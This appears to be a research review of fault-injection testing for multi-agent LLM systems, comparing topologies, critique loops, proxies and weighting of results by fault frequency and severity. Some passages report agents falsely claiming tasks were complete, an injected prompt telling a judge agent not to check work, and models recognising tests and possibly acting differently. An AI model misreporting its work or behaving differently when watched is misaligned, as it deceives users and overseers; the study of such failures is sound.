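Tracing which versions of the work reach the deciding agent helps explain the results. In MAD, one of Huang and colleagues' two hierarchies, two agents debate a question and a judge gives the final answer. They made one debater faulty, so the judge still heard from the other. They attribute the resilience of hierarchies to having a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer.

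In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the Supervisor in the hierarchy depends on one message from one Worker, as the Verifier in the chain does, so it has no second version to compare with that message.

| Design | What reaches the final agent |
|---|---|
| Chain (Zhou and colleagues) | One Worker's evidence, by one route |
| Hierarchy (Zhou and colleagues) | One Worker's evidence, by one route |
| Flat (Zhou and colleagues) | One Worker's evidence, by two routes |
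| Debate hierarchy (Huang and colleagues) | Answers from two debaters |

The first two designs performed almost identically. The Flat team did better because the fault left its second copy of the evidence undamaged.

The results for faults at different stages support this explanation. The Flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the chain's when the evidence handoff was lost, and 42.3 points higher when the handoff arrived with altered content. For faults in earlier requests or tool results, the topologies differed by less than one point, because the Worker had not yet produced the evidence that the second route would carry.

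The size of the Flat team's overall lead therefore depends on where the tester injects faults. In the main experiment, five of the six faults affected the evidence handoff, where the extra route helps. The comparison of stages used five faults, only two of them at the handoff. The Flat team's lead averaged about 22 points across those five, less than half of the 50-point gap in the first table.

The two kinds of redundancy also protect against different faults. Suppose the Worker misreads a page and reports the wrong book title. The Flat team's second route doesn't help, because it carries the same mistake. A second Worker that reads the page independently could reveal the error. But two Workers don't help if the Planner asks both for the wrong book.

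A hierarchy also doesn't protect against a fault in the agent at the top. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues never made the agent with the final say faulty. In their smaller programming test, Camel and MetaGPT both scored lower when the faulty agent gave instructions than when it carried them out. Camel scored 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the agent writing the code was. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

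A tester comparing topologies can list, for each injection point, the routes by which correct information could still reach the final agent. The test should include points with and without such a route, with separate results for each group. Otherwise, the choice of injection points may determine which topology appears more reliable.

### Critique loops and shared messages

A team of agents can also recover by revising its work. In Table-Critic, a judging agent sends flawed answers to another agent for correction, while MetaGPT passes work down a fixed sequence. When Jia and colleagues injected plans that no agent could carry out, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its usual successes with both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5. MetaGPT kept 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3 and 55.9% with GPT-5. When one agent had conflicting roles, Table-Critic kept 79% to 91%, Camel 61% to 70% and MetaGPT 24% to 32%.

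MetaGPT's safeguard, a shared message pool, helps only if an agent uses it well. When the injector replaced a fact with a plausible false one, MetaGPT kept 45.3% of its successes with GPT-5 but 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 comparing what it received with the original task.

Neither safeguard helps much if the original task is faulty. When user instructions were contradictory or vague, Table-Critic kept only 16.7% to 40.5% of its successes. Presumably its judge read the same faulty request as the other agents and had no better version to check against.

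The evidence for critique loops is weaker than these gaps suggest, because each team did different work. A bad plan may be easier to correct when the task is reading a table than when it is writing a program. To measure what the loop contributes, a tester would have to remove it from Table-Critic and give the team the same questions again.

Longer discussion doesn't guarantee that agents will fix an error, either. After Huang and colleagues injected errors into Camel's programming work, successful runs averaged 8.9 rounds of conversation and failed runs averaged 11.6. The failed runs probably involved harder tasks, which the extra rounds didn't solve.

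### When following instructions makes things worse

In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, the more capable model did far worse. For a fault they call Blind Trust, they changed the prompt of Table-Critic's judge so that it had to trust the answering agent without checking, and then put errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, Table-Critic still solved 22 of the 348 tasks it had solved without the fault (6.3%). With DeepSeek-V3, it still solved 221 of 313 (70.6%). The gap is much too large to be due to chance in single runs.

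GPT-5's judge generally obeyed the instruction and accepted the errors. DeepSeek-V3's judge often ignored it and questioned the answer, which started the usual correction. Jia and colleagues call this an accidental recovery mechanism.

Obeying a corrupted instruction is a reliability failure for the team as a whole, because a user who asks a question about a table and gets a wrong answer has not received correct service. The user cares little whether a model or a badly written prompt caused the error.

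The answer is less clear for the judge alone. The injected sentence told it not to check, and it didn't. This arguably removes the judge's function, so the test may measure only how well a model follows orders. But developers do write prompts that assume too much trust between agents, and the test shows how much damage one such sentence can do.

The result doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 is more reliable in general, because a model that ignores a harmful instruction may also ignore a useful one, such as a spending limit. To check for this, the tester needs a matching condition in which the instruction to trust a source is correct. A judge that overrides 70% of harmful instructions and only 5% of correct ones can tell them apart, but if it overrides 65% of the correct ones, it is overriding most instructions whether or not they are harmful.

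Jia and colleagues recommend that agents normally follow instructions but pause or report a problem when an instruction conflicts with other constraints or with feedback. Under this standard, a judge that reports the strange order has detected the fault, even if it doesn't finish the task. A developer can also build essential checks, like MetaGPT's message filter, into the program so that prompt changes can't disable them.

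### Does structure matter more than the model?

Zhou and colleagues compared changing the topology with changing the model in 1,408 fault cases that they ran with all three models and all three topologies. Switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the Flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes rescued almost entirely different runs.

This result is unsurprising for faults that cut the only route, because even a better model can't use evidence that never reaches it. The model mattered more when the evidence arrived. The Flat team lost between 36.8% and 61.6% of the runs it would otherwise have completed, depending on the model, while the chain and the hierarchy lost about 97% with every model. None of the three models was among the strongest available, and a stronger one might more often request that a missing message be resent, if the topology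 allows it.

AgentChaos goes further. Its project page says the ranking of teams by robustness is identical for four models, and concludes that architecture determines robustness and model capability does not. The page's own results for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, contradict the first claim. The table gives the average number of percentage points by which faults lowered pass@1:

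| Team | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoMAC (evolving team) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |

MapCoder ranks last with all four models, while the other systems' ranks vary by model. EvoMAC loses the least of the systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it loses more than AutoGen and MAD with each of the other models. MAD ranks third with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and first with GPT-5.2 and Seed-1.8.

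The figures show that the MapCoder pipeline is fragile. It loses 24 to 27 points more than the next-worst team with every model, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it also comes last on five other benchmarks. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for chains. For the other three teams, the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of structure. With the same model, the best and worst of them differ by 1.4 to 5.7 points, while changing a team's model can shift its loss by 5.1 to 6.5 points.

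Even those small differences are uncertain, because the table has no confidence intervals. A loss in points also ignores the starting score, and a team that solves more problems has more points to lose. AgentChaos reports that the sturdier designs lose their advantage when a fault affects every call to the model. This is to be expected, since no undamaged reply remains.

### Sending a message again or checking its content

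Zhou and colleagues tested two protections that respond to different faults. Execution-side protection sends a lost request again and discards duplicates, so that an intended action happens once. Evidence protection checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and if it isn't, fetches the information again from the source. The main comparison had 1,098 runs:

| Fault | Success without protection | Success with the better protection | Better protection |
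|---|---|---|---|
| Message lost | 0% | 100% | Execution-side |
| Message duplicated | 0% | 100% | Execution-side |
| Part of the content missing | 55.6% | 100% | Evidence |
| Identity in the evidence corrupted | 50.0% | 100% | Evidence |

A fifth fault, the delivery of an old message, caused no failures in these tasks even without protection.

This experiment tested each protection on faults it was not built for, and neither could replace the other. Of the 106 runs that failed without protection, the execution-side measures rescued 72 and the evidence checks rescued the other 34, with no overlap. Resending an incomplete message produces another incomplete message, and checking evidence doesn't help an agent that is still waiting for its request. Together, the two protections raised the success rate to 100% under all five faults.

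On the Reddit tasks, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when content was missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when content was altered. Clean runs also had a 77.8% success rate, so the protection removed all the damage from the faults but not the team's ordinary failures.

Evidence protection fails if the fault also affects the new delivery and no other route remains, as happened in the chain when the injector corrupted every attempt. Resending the Worker's stored evidence doesn't help if the stored version is already wrong. The team then has to return to the original page, which may be impossible if a price has since changed or a tool works only once.

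### Agents that review each other's work

Huang and colleagues proposed two protections that rely on a model's judgment. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's prompt that encourages it to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages between the others and corrects errors. In Self-collaboration, a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester, the programming scores were:

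| Injected errors | No protection | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| By AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| By AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

AutoTransform rewrites an agent's prompt, and AutoInject alters its messages. Used together, the two protections recovered 96.4% of the loss caused by AutoTransform and 93.2% of the loss caused by AutoInject, without lowering the score when there were no errors.

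Huang and colleagues modelled the Challenger on AutoTransform and the Inspector on AutoInject, but each protection worked better against the other injector. Either may therefore catch a range of content errors, although the two injectors are similar in that both put plausible mistakes into an agent's work.

A reviewer can also believe a false claim that a bug has been fixed. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent pointed out a bug in a line of code. The other agent returned the same line with a comment that it had fixed the bug, and the first agent approved it. All six systems could make this mistake. Where possible, running the code would be a better check than reading it.

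Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, retested the Challenger and Inspector on other faults. They terminated agents at random, damaged prompts, and damaged outputs by replacing, deleting or shuffling words. Averaged over their four benchmarks in software development, tool use and science, the success rates were:

| Condition | Challenger and Inspector | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 52.1% | 58.8% |
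| Agents terminated | 15.1% | 54.2% |
| Prompts damaged | 26.2% | 51.8% |
| Outputs damaged | 32.7% | 53.0% |
| All three | 5.4% | 50.3% |

The near-complete recovery in the original study did not carry over. The weakness against terminated agents is easy to explain, since a reviewer can't correct a message that nobody writes. The result for damaged outputs is more informative because correcting messages is the Inspector's job. The pair identified about 89% of the affected agents in that condition, yet the team failed most tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the pair reports too many faults, but their detection measure can't confirm this because it doesn't count false alarms.

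### Replacing a failing agent

MA-Mesh, the system in the last column, adds a program called a proxy to each agent and sends all messages through these proxies. Before the run, a language model writes criteria for what each agent should deliver. The proxy then works in these steps:

1. It sends the request to its agent and waits for a limited time.
2. It checks the result against the criteria, from the point of view of an agent that depends on it.
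3. If the result falls short, it returns feedback and asks for a new version.
4. If the agent times out or keeps failing the check, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement with a revised description of the role.

Checking and replacement depend on each other. On web development tasks with all three kinds of fault, the full system succeeded in 49.8% of cases. The success rate fell to 17.6% without the checks, 4.1% without replacement, and zero without the proxies.

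MA-Mesh also designs its own teams, so part of its lead over the Challenger and Inspector could come from better teams. Lee and colleagues addressed this by adding the proxies to existing teams. On tasks that involved building programs with graphical interfaces, MetaGPT's success rate rose from 7.4% to 66.9% when agents were terminated, and from 22.6% to 59.1% when outputs were damaged. These gains are clearly due to the proxies.

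Protection can be inexpensive. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, model calls for MA-Mesh's protective parts cost $0.055 per task, compared with $0.155 for the Challenger and Inspector. The whole system took 4.5 minutes instead of 8.3, partly because more of its agents worked in parallel.

Besides their three main faults, Lee and colleagues tested hostile instructions, unreliable tools, and disturbances to the processors, disks and network of a cloud system. MA-Mesh did better than the Challenger and Inspector in every case. Its lead was small when tools failed or returned noisy results, problems that a new agent calling the same tool would still face. On GAIA, the lead averaged 4.6 points for these tool faults, compared with 6 to 21 points for the main faults.

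MA-Mesh assumes that its proxies and meta-agent never fail, and Lee and colleagues leave such failures to the underlying infrastructure. But every message passes through a proxy, and a proxy with a wrong criterion could repeatedly reject good work and replace an agent that was doing its job. Results also depend on the model the proxies use. When Lee and colleagues gave only the proxies a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate on graphical interface tasks with damaged outputs rose from 67.9% to 85.8%. A fair test of MA-Mesh would inject faults into the proxies too.

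### Choosing a repair to fit the cause

Another approach puts recovery in the orchestrator, the program that runs an agent's steps and tool calls. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests this approach on single agents, mostly in simulations without a live language model. The orchestrator classifies each problem and looks up a suitable response. It retries after a timeout, repairs a malformed request, and fetches fresh documents when the old ones are outdated. A verifier then checks the result, and a fixed budget prevents endless attempts.

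In 100 simulated tasks with varying rates of faults, this orchestrator succeeded in 98.8% of runs. Retrying every failed step succeeded in 94.5%, and making a new plan each time succeeded in 93.8%. The advantage was larger when recovery attempts were scarce:

| Method | 1 recovery attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched repair | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
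| New plan | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

With five attempts, simple retries work almost as well as matching the repair to the cause. Matching is most useful when each attempt is slow, expensive or risky.

The test conditions favoured the orchestrator because its table of repairs covers all seven injected faults, including timeouts, malformed outputs and outdated information. It recovered from every case of outdated or contradictory information, which shows that the table works when the diagnosis is right. The experiment did not include faults missing from the table or faults whose symptoms suggested the wrong cause. If the orchestrator misdiagnosed a permission error and retried, for example, it would waste the budget.

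The verifier made no difference when faults came with an error signal. When tools instead returned plausible but wrong results, the verifier reduced silent failures from 17.6% of answers to none. Suresh Babu and Agrawal claim this only for their simulated faults, because a verifier in real use may lack the evidence to recognise a wrong answer.

Four other methods in the same experiment also had no verifier. None of the five could notice the false results, yet their silent failure rates ranged from 13.2% to 17.6%. The random seed that placed the faults depended partly on the method, so the methods probably faced somewhat different faults. The spread of 4.4 points is about as large as the orchestrator's overall lead over simple retries, so differences in the faults could explain that lead. Its lead at the highest fault rates, 97.3% against 86.7%, is harder to explain by such differences.

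In the main test with a live model, simple retries, new plans and matched repairs succeeded in all 30 of their runs. The test shows that the orchestrator can work with a real model, but not that it improves success.

### Voting when most agents are wrong

A flat group can also vote, so that no single agent decides, but an ordinary majority vote fails if most agents are wrong. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, therefore give more weight to agents whose answers seem more certain. Their method, CP-WBFT, belongs to research on Byzantine faults, in which a component can behave in any way, including sending misleading messages. They report high accuracy even when 85.7% of the agents (six in seven) were faulty.

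An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), found that the benefit was least evident in constrained topologies such as chains. An agent in a chain receives answers from only one neighbour, so it has few to compare. The most successful version of the method estimated confidence from the model's internal state.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes CP-WBFT for relying on faulty agents to report their confidence honestly. It proposes that the agent receiving an answer should judge the answer's credibility. Accidental faults can cause a similar problem. A Worker that reads an outdated page may be entirely confident in the wrong book title, and if most of the group has read the same page, weighting their votes by confidence won't correct the error.

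## Judging what the results say about real use

A fault-injection test measures how often a team of agents fails once a fault has occurred. To predict failures in real use, a tester has to multiply that rate by how often the fault occurs in real use, which the test can't measure.

### Weighting each fault by its frequency

Suppose timeouts occur in 5% of runs and cause failure in 5% of those, while partial messages occur in 0.5% of runs and cause failure in 80% of those:

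| Fault | Runs with the fault | Failures among those runs | Addition to the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Partial message | 0.5% | 80% | 0.40% |

The team survives 95% of timeouts and 20% of partial messages. Timeouts are ten times as common, so the team survives about 88% of all the faults it meets, well above the unweighted average of 57.5%. Partial messages still cause more failed runs, about 400 in every 100,000, compared with about 250 for timeouts.

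The two contributions add up to 0.65%, but only if clean runs always succeed. If the team also fails in 4% of clean runs, timeouts raise the failure rate by one percentage point, and their contribution falls to 0.05%. Each fault's contribution is therefore its frequency multiplied by the difference between the failure rates with and without it.

The sum also assumes that the faults occur independently and don't make each other worse. Independent faults would coincide in only one run in 4,000, but an overloaded network could cause both at once. If every run with a partial message also had a timeout, and the combination always caused failure, the total would be 0.725%. Measuring the harm from the combination requires runs with both faults.

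The frequency has to refer to whole runs, but monitoring software often counts errors per call. If each call has an independent 1% chance of an error, about 5% of runs with five calls contain at least one, compared with about 40% of runs with 50 calls. A frequency measured with one agent design may also be wrong for another. When Iannillo and colleagues used the same fault settings with three agent frameworks, the average run received 8.6 faults in one framework and 2.3 and 1.8 in the others.

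A good test deliberately includes a larger share of rare cases than real use does, so its results need weighting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example about automated graders. In normal use, 950 of every 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A natural sample of 100 contains only two defective items, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 items of each type measures detection much better, but the tester must then weight the results by the natural frequencies to estimate overall performance.

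### Weighting by severity

Two faults that cause equally many failures can do very different amounts of harm. To include severity, the tester adds a third factor:

expected harm = Σ frequency × added failure rate × average cost of a failure

Suppose a failure after a timeout leads to a duplicate payment that costs $100 to correct, while a failure after a partial message leaves a gap in a summary that costs $5 in staff time. In 100,000 runs, timeouts would cost $25,000 and partial messages $2,000, even though partial messages cause more failures.

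The harm a failure would cause is often hard to estimate. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) rank agents' actions mainly by how hard they are to reverse, from reading data and drafting text to moving money and filing reports with regulators. A tester could use such a ranking as a rough scale of severity. Average severity can be low even when a rare failure is disastrous, so some outcomes, such as an unauthorised payment, need a separate limit.

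Human review can reduce the harm that reaches users, but only if reviewers read what they approve. Hsu and colleagues propose testing this by occasionally showing reviewers proposals that are wrong but harmless, and blocking those proposals before they take effect.

### How often faults occur

The best operational figures concern errors that software can count. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses monitoring data from more than a thousand of the company's customers. In February 2026, 5% of calls to language models returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from exceeding a rate limit. In March, the error rate was 2%, and almost a third of the errors came from rate limits. Rate-limit errors fell from about 3% of calls to about 0.7% in one month. A tester who weighted rate-limit errors by February's figure would have overestimated their effect in March more than fourfold.

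These customers are not a random sample of organisations that use AI, and most of the agents did not work in teams. For 59% of requests, the agent application made only one service call.

Benchmarks with live tools are another source of evidence. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks each, using tools on 36 real servers. The servers returned genuine rate limits, temporary errors and mismatched data formats. An automated diagnosis attributed 10.3% of about 6,900 failures to the agent not recovering from an error.

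Failed recovery can account for a larger share of one model's failures than another's, yet cause a smaller share of its tasks to fail. It accounted for 12.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 5.7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But Opus failed 20.9% of its tasks and Haiku 59.8%, so failed recovery caused about 2.5% of Opus's tasks to fail and about 3.4% of Haiku's. These last two percentages depend on both how often errors occurred and how often they caused failure, and the diagnosis can't separate the two because it covers only failed tasks.

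Error rates also vary widely between tools. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, recorded errors in 11.0% of terminal commands, 5.2% of calls to a database of company filings and 0.3% of file operations. The agents recovered from most of these errors within the same run. Many terminal errors came from agents writing bad commands, so the terminal error rate doesn't measure how often the tool itself fails.

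Visible errors may explain few of the failures in such tests. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.6's work with ServiceNow, a system for managing business processes, and found comparable error rates in successful and failed tasks. The agent generally recovered from individual errors and failed for other reasons.

Silent faults are harder to count. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 tools in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for agents, and found that many failures arose because a tool's interface exposed only part of the underlying data. The audit shows that such faults occur without injection, but its cases are meant as illustrations, not as a representative sample.

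*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from a live environment, where 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, chat, files and persistent memory. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Some of the researchers were trying to cause trouble, and the 11 published cases don't show how often agents make such false reports.

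In the example above, a tester could probably measure how often timeouts occur but might have to guess how often partial messages do. The tester can then calculate a break-even point, which here is 0.31% of runs (0.25% divided by 80%). Above that rate, partial messages cause more failures than timeouts. The tester can also report a range. If partial messages occur in 0.1% to 2% of runs, they add 0.08 to 1.6 percentage points to the failure rate.

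### Injected and natural faults

No published study appears to have compared how a team of agents detects and recovers from injected faults with how the same team handles naturally occurring ones. Several studies combine the two kinds or compare their form, which is a weaker test.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested single agents on 10,626 cases, some from natural errors and some from errors injected into correct runs. Its main results combine both groups, so they don't show whether the injected errors were easier to recover from. *Aegis* (2025) injected errors into runs of six multi-agent systems and compared the text of the resulting traces with real failures. The synthetic traces differed from the real ones about as much as two real collections differed from each other, but similar text doesn't prove that agents recover equally well from injected and real errors.

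Natural errors can also occur at different times from injected ones. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) used data with errors placed at randomly chosen steps, but the decisive errors in a set of real failures tended to come early. The researchers therefore also built versions of their data with different error positions.

The time available for an error to spread may differ even more. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found a median error horizon of 17 steps in agents that operate computers. In an older collection of phone tasks, runs averaged only 3.8 steps, and a correction immediately followed each inserted error. An agent that handles those errors well may still miss one that stays hidden for many steps.

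Fault injectors should not be assumed equivalent, because two of them can produce similar failure rates but different kinds of failure. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults written by a language model with faults from a rule-based tool in OpenStack, a conventional cloud software system. The language model's faults caused observable failures in 44 of 79 runs (56%), and the rule-based faults did so in 21 of 43 (49%). But when both methods altered the same functions, the language model's faults caused more visible crashes and the rule-based faults caused more silent corruption.

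Results from injected faults may not carry over to natural errors, even when the two have the same form. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models were trained to correct injected mistakes that closely matched their own, but they still didn't learn to correct their own mistakes. This is evidence about training rather than testing, but it suggests that testers should check directly whether their results carry over.

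The records of a team of agents already in use can help check the test's predictions. If they contain 5,000 natural timeouts, the example test predicts about 250 failures among those runs. A count of 500 would suggest that natural timeouts are more harmful than the injected ones, or that they affect harder tasks. The comparison works only for faults that appear in the records.

### Whether agents recognise a staged fault

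Agents might also check more carefully if they suspect they are being tested. No published study seems to have examined this for injected faults, so the nearest evidence comes from safety tests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that signs of models recognising an evaluation were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulated deployments, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Realistic surroundings therefore seem to make models much less likely to recognise that they are being tested.

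A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the study found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. If suspicion does make agents more careful, fault-injection tests will overestimate how often agents detect faults in real use.

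Testers can reduce the risk by using realistic tasks and error messages. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that replays a real agent's work and adds the test at the end. A tester could similarly inject a fault late in a recorded run. Some injectors tag altered tool results so that logging software can identify them, and the tester should make sure the model never sees the tag.

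### What a test report should contain

Readers need enough detail to apply their own weights and judge whether the test resembles their system. A report should therefore include:

- the exact content, duration and injection point of each fault
- the number of planned and applied faults
- the results of clean runs, including false alarms
- the number of tasks and repetitions
- detection, repair and failure rates for each fault, with confidence intervals
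- the model, prompts, topology and software versions
- known differences between the test and real use, such as tools, data, permissions and response times
- the minimum results, and when the tester set them

The report should also count the runs that graders couldn't classify. *SSCBench* lists such runs separately, along with those in which the agent never used the affected fact. If 80 of 100 runs have a clear outcome and eight of those 80 fail, the failure rate is 10% among the clear cases but could be from 8% to 28% across all 100.

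The whole confidence interval should meet a reliability requirement, not just the measured rate. Suppose the team must fail in fewer than 10% of runs with an injected timeout. Five failures in 100 independent runs give a rate of 5%, but the 95% interval extends from about 2% to 11%, so the result is inconclusive. Fifteen failures in 300 such runs give the same rate, but the interval extends from about 3% to 8%, which meets the requirement. Setting the limit and the number of runs beforehand prevents the tester from choosing a limit that the team has already met.

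### Two approaches to minimum results

*AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, on testing agents. In a working draft for banks and other financial institutions, Hsu and colleagues propose giving each agent system in use a profile that states what the agent may do, under which conditions and with which safeguards.

| | AWS | Reliability profiles |
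|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Check that fallbacks work | Support a specific claim about one system in use |
| Minimum results | Expected fallback, acceptable loss of function and recovery time | Pass-or-fail conditions, with separate measures of performance |
| Timing | At least monthly, with larger exercises each quarter | When issuing a profile, and again after it expires or becomes void |
| Result of failing | Blocks the release | Blocks the profile |
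| Tester | The organisation | The organisation or an independent assessor |

AWS's guidance is easier to apply now because it fits into developers' existing release process. But its examples are mainly infrastructure faults, such as rate limits, failed servers and broken network connections. A team could pass all of those tests and still accept a wrong book title.

The profiles also cover outdated data, conflicting instructions, and failures when one agent delegates work to another. For a team, the profile records how the agents communicate and which agents may delegate which tasks. Tests cover the whole team, because several agents together may complete an action that none could perform alone. One example profile, for an agent that reviews possible financial crimes, counts any invented fact in a draft report as a failure, however good the other results are.

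Both approaches leave the numerical limits to the organisation. Hsu and colleagues also list as open questions how many repetitions a test needs and which measures best predict real incidents. A profile would make a claim easier to check, but nobody has yet shown that a better profile means fewer incidents.

### One score or several

A single score makes systems easy to rank, but its meaning depends on which faults the tester includes. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent set-ups, which passed an average of 93 of 120 scenarios, or 77%. Without the simulated attacks, the average falls to 70%. The agents also coped far better with tool errors than with bad data, a difference that neither average reflects.

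The overall ranking can also mislead a developer who is mainly concerned with one kind of fault. The set-up using Llama had the lowest total, 77 of 120, and the one using DeepSeek had the highest, 105. Yet both passed seven of the ten scenarios with contradictory data, and no other set-up passed as many. Ten scenarios are too few to rank the set-ups reliably on this fault, but the total score would have hidden even a large and consistent difference in how they handled it.

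A developer still has to decide whether to release a team. A failure rate weighted by frequency and severity suits this decision because its weights have a clear meaning and other users can replace them with their own. Hsu and colleagues keep measures separate and don't let high average performance compensate for a failed safety condition. The two methods work well together if the tester applies the safety conditions first, publishes the separate rates, and calculates a weighted total for a stated use.

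### When to test again

Test results describe one version of a team, and a small change to the team can invalidate them. When Woo and colleagues removed a failed call from the conversation and noted its error in the user's earlier message, one model almost never stopped after a permission error. Adding one sentence about trusting another agent had a similarly large effect on MetaGPT.

Changing the model can also change how often errors occur. In *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), a multi-agent system running on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed to start a database update properly in 89% of tasks that involved images. The 32-billion-parameter version made no errors, but the 72-billion-parameter version made 40, so systems that use larger models still need testing.

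Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, and changes are frequent. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use at least three models. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between changes that void a profile, those that require only some new tests, and those that have no effect. A new model, or a new way for agents to delegate work, would usually void the profile if it could alter the tested behaviour. Their example profiles also expire after a month, even if nothing changes.

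A short test after smaller changes can catch large problems. Suppose a team normally fails in 5% of runs with a particular fault, and the developer blocks a release after five or more failures in 30 independent runs. This rule would block an unchanged team about 1.6% of the time. It would catch a rise in the failure rate to 30% about 97% of the time, but a rise to 10% only about 18% of the time. A team that passes the short test may therefore be less reliable than before, so the developer still needs to run a full test at regular intervals.

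The weights need updating too. A new version of a team may make more calls, and a provider may change its rate limits, so users can experience more failures even if the team handles each fault as well as before.
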